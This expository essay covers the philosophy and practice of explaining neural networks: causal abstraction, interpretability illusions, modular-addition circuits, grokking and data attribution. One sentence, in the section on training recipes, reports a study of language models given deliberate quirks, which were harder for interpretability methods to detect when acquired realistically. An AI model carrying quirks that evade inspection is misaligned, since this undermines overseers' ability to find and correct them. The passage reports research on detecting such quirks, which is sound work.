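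Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report an *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to study how the small language model GPT-2 adds three numbers between 1 and 10. At each layer, the paper compares the scores on this measure of algorithms that have already added different pairs of numbers, or all three.

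The method can also reveal differences between networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One, based on the language model BERT, got 88% of new pairs right, and the other, which had an older design, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based network partly followed the steps of a logical algorithm, but gave no sign that the other network did.

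Often no separate group of neurons corresponds to a variable. A network might represent one variable in the sum of two neurons' activations and another in the difference between them. To change only the first variable, researchers convert the two activations to a sum and a difference, replace the base run's sum with the source run's, and convert back. If the base run has activations of 1 and 2 and the source run has 6 and 1, the result keeps the base difference of −1 and takes the source sum of 7, which gives activations of 3 and 4. This conversion is an *alignment map*. Apart from a change of scale, taking sums and differences amounts to a rotation of the axes, and a procedure called distributed alignment search finds useful rotations by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues report a case in which researchers found no match between an algorithm and groups of neurons until they applied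 a rotation. The network was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, with both containing matching objects or both containing mismatched ones.

### Backups and unnatural states

Suppose an assassin shoots a victim, and a second assassin would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died anyway, so the death does not depend on the first shot, although the first shot caused it. Lewis's answer is that the first shot is a cause because a chain of dependence links it to the death. The death depends on the bullet being in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has put the gun away, and the bullet's flight depends on the first shot.

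Neural networks contain similar backups. When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components sometimes take over some of its work. Suppose component A normally adds 5 points to the score of the right answer, and component B adds nothing unless A is missing, in which case it adds 4. Removing A lowers the score by only 1 point, so a researcher could conclude that A hardly matters. If the researcher follows Lewis's reasoning about the bullet and holds B at its usual value while removing A, the score falls by the full 5 points, but this requires knowing or guessing that B is there.

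Interventions can also put a network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Setting an activation to zero may do this if the activation is normally never near zero. Swapping in values from a real run is safer, but the combination may still be new. In the example of the sum and the difference, neither run had activations of 3 and 4 together. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

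A dispute over this began when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called interpretability illusions. A network may contain one direction in its activations that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and another that would affect the output but never varies in normal use. If a researcher swaps activations along a line between the two, the variation in the first can carry over into the second. The output then changes as predicted, but through a pathway that was dormant until the researcher intervened. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no effect on the output does not by itself make an explanation wrong, and that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that part of the disagreement is about what people want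 from an explanation.

### 45,702 explanations of one tiny network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x". Explaining the network means identifying which of these it uses, and where.

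The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed every *circuit*, a part of the network with its connections, and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation that fitted its activations. This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

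Starting from algorithms instead, the researchers listed 56 logical formulas for XOR and tested two of them with interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each of the two algorithms. The two searches together produced 45,702 explanations. Most were incompatible by the researchers' definition, meaning that they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. That definition may be too strict, since a network could compute the same thing in two places, and both explanations would then be partly right.

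Having only four possible inputs may partly explain why the task allowed so many explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had just one valid alignment, and none had just one interpretation of its circuits. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked equally well.

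Some philosophers would not be troubled by these numbers. Pluralists hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations because people ask different questions about it, as with the causal and historical explanations of the humming bridge. This reply does not cover the results of Méloux and colleagues, who kept the question and the standards fixed. A pragmatist could instead accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer with a specific purpose, but it gives up the claim to have found *the* algorithm that the network runs. Perhaps no evidence could ever settle which algorithm that is. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

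They also consider stricter tests. One is to choose the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They find it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of a network's states and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out.

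Two papers make the difficulty more precise but do not remove it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not settle where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments are not unique and compares networks using compressed versions of their circuits.

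### When the alignment map does the work

Using rotations as alignment maps assumes that a network represents variables along straight directions in its activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

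- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some state of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gets the task right.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third conditions. If the input can be identified from the activations, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them, whatever the network does with that input. After the swap, the map only has to convert the result into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Both conditions can fail in practice, though the researchers argue that both hold approximately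 for language models.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They trained flexible maps, themselves small neural networks, on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The algorithm decided which of two names came next, as in the story about the mango. Only the larger models learned to do this, and the 410-million-weight model began to do so after about 3,000 training steps. Yet the most flexible map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of that model's training, and even before training, when its weights were random. Maps reached perfect accuracy on models of every size with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any algorithm, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

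The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-weight model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. Geiger and colleagues build such a limit into their definition, so whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map. But researchers have found such variables in small networks, and there is no agreed rule for how complicated a map may be. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

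*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that allowing only linear maps is not enough. Its thought experiment adds one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron's value, g, is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing later in the model is connected to the neuron, so it cannot affect the output. The position along a separate direction, n, controls whether the next verb is singular (n negative) or plural (n positive).

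Suppose that g is −1 and n is −0.5 for the base input, "the man", and that g is +1 and n is −0.5 for the source, "the woman". If we replace the base's sum g + n with the source's and keep the base's difference g − n, the sum becomes 0.5 and the difference stays at −0.5. Converting back gives g = 0 and n = +0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The experiment wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects. The map has moved information from a neuron that the model doesn't use into a direction that it does. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*. They proved that a linear map can always create one if one direction clearly separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the inputs in each group lie close enough together. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

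They then looked for parasites in real models, using rotations plus an adjustment to just two coordinates. In a model with a billion weights, they found a map that made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A case in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, was more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does this too, replacing its carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The swaps worked well, but when the researchers deleted the two coordinates that supposedly represented the carry, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Deleting two random coordinates gave almost the same result. They acknowledge that backup components could be hiding some of the effect.

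Tests on new inputs catch some false alignments. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with different names, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. But other flexible maps worked on unseen inputs, and the parasites also passed tests on sentences and sums held back from training.

Sutter and colleagues found a clearer sign of a parasite by mapping which verb form the model produces at each point in the two coordinates. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and inputs with plural subjects lay in the region where it produces plural ones. For the false link between gender and verbs, the masculine and feminine inputs were well separated, but both lay in the singular region, and only the researchers'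 swaps moved any of them into the plural region.

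## Structural explanation: parts and their organisation

A watchmaker can explain how a mechanical watch keeps time by describing the spring, the gears and the balance wheel and how they fit together. In his 1978 paper *Structural Explanation*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin described this kind of answer as explaining a complex thing's properties or behaviour by its structure, meaning its constituents and the relations between them. Causal experiments can show which parts make a difference, but a structural explanation must also include what each part does.

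### Capacities, mechanisms and connections

Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation must include about the parts. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that we can explain a system's capacity by analysing it into simpler capacities, organised so that exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. On an assembly line, for example, nobody needs to know how to build a whole car, because each worker does one small task and the line puts the tasks in order. Cummins thought such an analysis explains more when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so saying that a calculator multiplies because it contains a multiplying unit explains very little.

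Cummins's analysis does not have to specify where in the system each capacity is located. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set a stricter requirement, that an explanation describe a mechanism, which they defined as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* ("explainable AI"), researchers look for a mechanism by *decomposing* the behaviour into smaller functions and then *localising* each function in some part of the system. They stop at parts that their field regards as unproblematic, such as molecules in neuroscience.

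Sometimes the pattern of connections is enough to explain a result. In the eighteenth century, Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could find a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed why. Each time walkers pass through an area, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did. This explanation mentions no activities, and it would work equally well for corridors or cables. But it shares a problem with the flagpole example, because the reasoning also works backwards. If someone completes such a walk in another city, we can deduce that at most two of its areas have an odd number of bridges, but the walk doesn't explain why the city has that layout.

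### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

A car's hubcaps are parts of the car but not of the mechanism that moves it. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, known as *mutual manipulability*, for telling the difference. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing what the part does can change the behaviour and if changing the behaviour can change what the part does. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes it worse at learning a maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity of cells in its hippocampus.

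Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second half of the test does not fit Woodward's definition of an intervention. An intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. But the rat's maze-learning consists partly of activity in its hippocampus, so nobody can change the learning first and let the change spread to the hippocampus. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experimenters change the conditions that start the behaviour, here by putting the rat in the maze, and then look for parts on the causal path from those conditions to the result. This avoids the objection but makes the test much less selective for a neural network, where almost every neuron lies on some path from input to output.

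The objection does show how a structural explanation differs from a causal history. A history of the rat's success might include its earlier training, which was over before the rat entered the maze. The activity in the hippocampus happens while the rat is finding its way and is part of that process. Within the mechanism, one part's activity still causes another's, but the parts do not cause the whole the way a spark causes a fire.

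### A network that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the best-known structural explanation of a whole neural network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, to add two whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 numbers, so 100 + 30 gives 130 − 113 = 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right as well.

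A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that the network works with angles instead:

1. It places each number on a circle. At *frequency* k, each step from one number to the next turns the point by k × 360° ÷ 113. The network represents the point by the cosine and sine of its angle. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of theirs. If A and B are the angles for the two inputs, then

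cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

3. It gives every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, a score for how close its angle C is to the sum:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

4. It adds up each answer's scores from the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

We can check this for 100 + 30 at frequency 14, where each step turns the point by about 44.6°. After twelve full turns, 100 ends up at 140.2°. After three full turns, 30 ends up at 258.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.77 and 0.64 for 100, and −0.21 and −0.98 for 30. Step 2 then gives

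cos(A + B) = (−0.77 × −0.21) − (0.64 × −0.98) = 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79
sin(A + B) = (0.64 × −0.21) + (−0.77 × −0.98) = −0.13 + 0.75 = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is exactly where 17 lies on this circle. In step 3, 17 therefore scores 0.79 × 0.79 + 0.62 × 0.62, which is 1 apart from rounding, and no answer can score higher. But 25 lies at 35.0°, only about 3° away, and scores 0.998. At this frequency alone, a little noise could tip the network into the wrong answer. The other frequencies prevent this, because 25 is far from 17 on some of their circles:

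| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

If all five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer has a higher total than 33 does. In the trained network, some frequencies count for more than others.

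Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Only six frequencies are prominent in the numbers that represent the inputs, and later parts of the network use five of them. The cosines in step 3 at those five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have activations that mostly follow a formula involving a single frequency.

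The researchers also intervened on the network by replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the values given by the formulas. The network's *loss*, the measure of error used in training, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss greatly, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. This suggests that the network's correct answers come from the five frequencies, but it also means that the description leaves out other things the network computes, which slightly hurt its performance.

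Step 2 is the hardest to find in the network's parts. It requires multiplying one cosine by another, but a neuron multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights, not by each other. Nanda and colleagues showed that the attention heads and neurons produce approximately the right products. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a simpler network, without attention, can get the right answer with ordinary neurons. Each neuron adds two cosines, one for each input, with randomly shifted angles, and replaces negative totals with zero. It then raises or lowers the score of each possible answer according to a third cosine, whose shift is the sum of the other two. One such neuron is unreliable, but the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

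### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that many of them use a different procedure, which they called the *pizza*. They used the name *clock* for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, because it adds angles the way we add hours on a clock face.

The pizza procedure also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The points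 closest to one line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

This avoids multiplying the inputs, but it has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although these pairs have different sums. All the lines cross at the centre, so the midpoint gives no information about the answer. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause trouble. The two procedures therefore predict different scores:

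clock: cos(A + B − C)
pizza: |cos((A − B) ÷ 2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor in the pizza's score is 1 if the inputs are at the same point and falls to 0 if they are opposite.

Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the procedures apart. They fixed one network's attention so that it treated all positions equally. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. With that one circle, the network was 33% accurate overall, and its accuracy dropped to zero for some differences between the inputs. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. As the researchers gradually strengthened the attention from one network to the next, the procedure switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles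 at all. Some of the rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those procedures for later work.

These results cast doubt on the *universality hypothesis*, the claim that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, write that if it were false, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". That seems too strong, since biologists learn a great deal about species that solve the same problem in different ways. But if every network needed its own explanation, the work would be much slower.

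Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, questioned whether the two procedures are really different. They analysed a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, grouping the neurons by frequency and examining the total each neuron computes before it replaces negative totals with zero. In both networks, two numbers for each pair of inputs captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's totals. These numbers were essentially the coordinates of the midpoint, so the supposed clock network resembled a pizza network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

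If they are right, Nanda and colleagues described the beginning and end of the computation correctly but were wrong about how such networks get from one to the other. The question does not seem settled. Zhong and colleagues relied largely on the networks' outputs and how sensitive these were to each input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms.

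Another way to reconcile the findings is to describe the networks more abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The networks narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the example of 100 + 30, frequency 14 left both 17 and 25 as good candidates, and frequency 35 ruled out 25. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow this strategy, much as two programs can carry out the same search while storing their data differently. They also showed that the number of frequencies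 a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted this prediction well.

The strategy may extend beyond addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that multiply modulo a prime number also add on circles. Every number except 0 is a power of one suitably chosen number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out. Without this reordering, the networks seem to use almost every frequency, which had suggested a messier procedure.

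### A looser fit in GPT-2

Language models are harder to take apart. Kevin Wang and colleagues made the best-known early attempt in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which looks at how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". Their explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Kristi" is repeated. Others pass this information to a later group of heads, which attend less to "Kristi" as a result and copy "Juana" to the output. The circuit also contains backups for the copying heads and a few heads that make the right answer less likely.

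To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with average values. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one. They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same group of heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. The two behaved similarly for many groups, but when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found groups for which the two differed a lot, and they acknowledged that their explanation still had gaps.

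Later work raised doubts about both the score and the explanation. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that scores like the 87% can change considerably with seemingly minor choices about how to remove the rest of the model. Such scores therefore depend on the test as well as the circuit. The same year, Jatin Nainani and colleagues tried sentences in which both names appear more than once. A procedure that eliminates the repeated name should fail on these, but the circuit still worked. The circuit apparently contained the right heads, but the description of what they do was too simple.

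### Mechanisms, sketches and levels

Some philosophers regard such work as the kind of mechanistic explanation that biologists give. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as if they were organisms, because training gives the networks an organisation that nobody designed. Their main example is a circuit of more than 50,000 weights that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found that early neurons in this circuit respond to simple edges and lines, and later ones combine these into curves. The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their own description, and it responded to curves in much the same way. This is a demanding test of the description, because a vague or mistaken one would probably not have produced a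 working copy.

Critics worry that neural networks cannot be divided into parts with separate functions at all. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be single neurons, and that how far a network can be divided varies, so researchers have to find out by trying. The examples here support the second point, since the network that adds divides much more neatly than GPT-2 does. But researchers chose modular addition because it is a small, well-understood task, so this network is weak evidence of how easily a large model would divide.

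Rabiza considers whether neural networks are genuine mechanisms. Strict mechanists want an explanation to include every causally relevant part, down to the physical ones, whereas researchers usually describe a network as mathematics that could run on many different machines. Rabiza answers that such descriptions are at least "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out some of the structure. A sketch is enough to explain the network that adds, because people who want to know how it gets 17 don't need to know about the chip. The GPT-2 explanation has more serious gaps, because it leaves out part of the computation itself.

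*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and scientists choose the level that suits their question. On this view, the abstract strategy that McCracken and colleagues describe and the details of a particular circuit can both be correct. But choosing a level doesn't settle the disagreement about the clock networks, because adding angles and taking midpoints are rival accounts of the same step at the same level.

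Williams and colleagues also argue that researchers who look inside networks should pay more attention to behaviour, especially in unusual cases where rival mechanisms would produce different results. Zhong and colleagues did this with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Nainani and colleagues did it with the repeated names, and found a mistake that the tests on ordinary sentences had missed.

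## Genetic explanation: how the system came to be this way

An anatomist can explain how penguins swim with their wings by describing the wings' bones and muscles, but this does not explain why a bird that cannot fly has wings. Penguins have wings because they evolved from birds that could fly. The draft chapter *Analysis* gives this as an example of a genetic explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) similarly separates the question of how people store memories of events from the question of how children develop the ability to recall them.

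*On Genetic Explanation* describes a genetic explanation as a sequence that ends with the fact to be explained. Hempel's example was the sale of indulgences in Martin Luther's time. Popes first released crusaders from penances, and later extended the offer to people who paid towards a crusade instead of joining one. For Hempel, listing these events in order explains the practice only if each stage makes the next at least fairly likely through some general principle, here perhaps one about what rulers do when they need money. The sequence also includes new facts that the earlier stages do not explain, such as the outbreak of a war. Hempel thought that historians seldom state their principles, so he called most of their explanations "explanation sketches" that need filling out.

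Many explanations of AI systems are sketches in this sense. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". Attributing this to a similar imbalance in its training pictures is only a sketch of an explanation. As Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, nobody knows the principle that connects the pictures with the outputs. Suppose we want the proportion of women a generator shows in a profession to match the real proportion. Training it on pictures with that proportion of women is not enough, and no existing training method achieves the match.

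### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the best way to understand a network is to look at its origin. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. People who study those lines understand them well enough to adapt them to new tasks. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

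The argument also needs a reason to expect that the weights have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. They think that recognising objects is like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts about thousands of objects has to store them. When researchers compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they could not easily get below about 100,000 numbers, and people could not understand those either.

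Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work, rather than how it works. Some neuroscientists hope for an intermediate description that summarises brain cells without tracking each one, as temperature and pressure do for the atoms of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for complicated abilities, because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, may not be interchangeable.

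The recipe is short, however, only because it names the training data instead of including them. Lillicrap and Kording admit that nobody could communicate the data so that a listener would understand them as a whole. By their own account, the data supply most of the information in the weights, so the part of the recipe that people understand leaves most of that information out. Deriving a network's behaviour from its recipe also means carrying out every step of training, which is far more work than running the finished network and no easier to follow. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already noted that researchers can know an artificial network's connections, learning rule and entire training history and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

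The network that adds modulo 113 is an exception to their pattern, because its finished mechanism can be described fairly briefly. They allow for such exceptions where the world itself is simple. They also leave open whether someone will find a language that describes complicated networks briefly, or prove that none exists.

### One recipe, many networks

If the same training recipe produces different mechanisms, it cannot by itself explain why a network has the mechanism it does. The random starting weights and the order of the training data usually depend on a number called the *seed*. Biderman and colleagues report that when networks are on the verge of acquiring a skill, runs that differ only in their seeds can fall into distinct clusters, which differ in their internal mechanisms and in how they respond to unfamiliar inputs.

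Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote *Position*, describes such a case in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*. Her colleagues had trained text classifiers many times and found that the resulting networks formed groups. The researchers looked at copies saved during training to see whether one group was simply further along the same path than the other. Some networks did move to the better group, but those near the centre of a group became more closely tied to it as training went on, so early differences could last.

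If the recipe includes the seed, it fixes the weights, at least on identical hardware and software. But "because the seed was 42" explains very little unless we know how seeds affect mechanisms. The seed resembles the new facts that enter Hempel's sequences from outside.

It seems better to say that a recipe explains what its runs have in common. Biderman and colleagues report that Curt Tigges and others found in 2024 that the broad mechanisms of language models stay consistent during training and across model sizes, while the particular neurons involved change a lot. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with different seeds, and even different designs, represent their inputs in similar ways, and more so as they get larger and perform better. They caution that the result depends heavily on how one measures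 similarity.

Different training methods can also produce the same behaviour with different internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes 61 language models that were given deliberate quirks using seven training methods, and matched so that they showed a given quirk equally strongly. How easily interpretability methods could uncover a quirk depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to uncover in models that had acquired them in a more realistic way.

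### How the addition network learned to add

The network that adds modulo 113 has an unusually well-documented history. When Nanda and colleagues trained it, it soon got the training pairs right but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them *grokking*.

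Because Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could check how much earlier versions relied on them. They measured the error when they kept only those frequencies in the output scores, and the error on the training pairs when they removed only those frequencies:

| Passes | Error on new pairs | Error with only the five frequencies | Error on training pairs without them |
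|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At first, the network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies, so it must be memorising them. During the next 8,000 passes, its error on the training and new pairs hardly changes, but its answers to the training pairs come to depend on the frequencies because the circuit for adding angles is forming while the memorised answers remain. In the last phase, the network loses the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs jumps only then because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, doing well on them requires both a general solution and no memorisation.

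The general principle behind this sequence seems to be *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising, so once the network can do both, weight decay pushes it towards adding angles. In tests by Nanda and colleagues, the jump came much later with less weight decay, and never came without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

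Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the theory predicted two effects that the researchers then confirmed. In *ungrokking*, a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In *semi-grokking*, a network generalises late and only partly. Confirming new predictions like these supports a theory more strongly than fitting it to events already known.

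*A Toy Model of Universality* found the same three phases, though with some overlap between them, in networks that learned the multiplication tables of groups. But Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), which repeats the addition task with a different set-up, the network answered every new pair correctly after only 1,939 steps.

### Leftovers of training

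A system's history can also show that a conspicuous structure does not do what it seems to do. Saphra compares some parts of neural networks to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem necessary for recognising cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that identified the neurons as remnants of an early stage of training.

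Preventing a neuron from forming tests whether the task requires such a neuron, while deleting it from a finished network tests whether that network now depends on it. Deletion could do damage even if a network could manage well without ever having had the neuron, because other parts may have developed around it. The addition network may also contain a leftover, the sixth frequency that its later parts hardly use. Examining earlier versions of the network could show whether this frequency was ever useful.

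Saphra thinks that some claims do not require a history. Researchers can establish that a neuron responds to French text by examining the finished model. Even during training, watching a structure and an ability appear together does not prove that one produced the other. Angelica Chen and colleagues noticed that a language model suddenly developed an internal structure for grammatical relations and soon afterwards became much better at difficult grammar. By changing when the structure formed, they confirmed that it had helped cause the improvement.

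### Tracing an output to training data

In *data attribution*, researchers look for the training examples most responsible for something a model does. The direct test is to remove some examples, retrain the model and see what changes. Repeating this for every question about a large model would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the result instead.

They should estimate different things depending on the question. Suppose two equally informative web pages describe the humming bridge, and a model is trained on one early and the other near the end. Later examples have a larger influence, so the second page affects this particular model more. But if we shuffled the pages and retrained many times, the two would matter equally on average. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse questions about a particular model with questions about the average across training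 runs.

The estimates have not been very accurate for large networks. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote in 2025 that existing methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, and they proposed a much more accurate method for a single fixed training run. It is difficult even to tell whether a text was in the training data. Biderman and colleagues cite tests on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, in which methods for detecting this barely beat random guessing.

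Sometimes no small set of training examples may be responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues report that when a model repeats a passage it saw only once, the passage often follows a template or a common pattern. The model can then reconstruct the passage from what it learned elsewhere, even though it may seem to have memorised it.

### Laws of training

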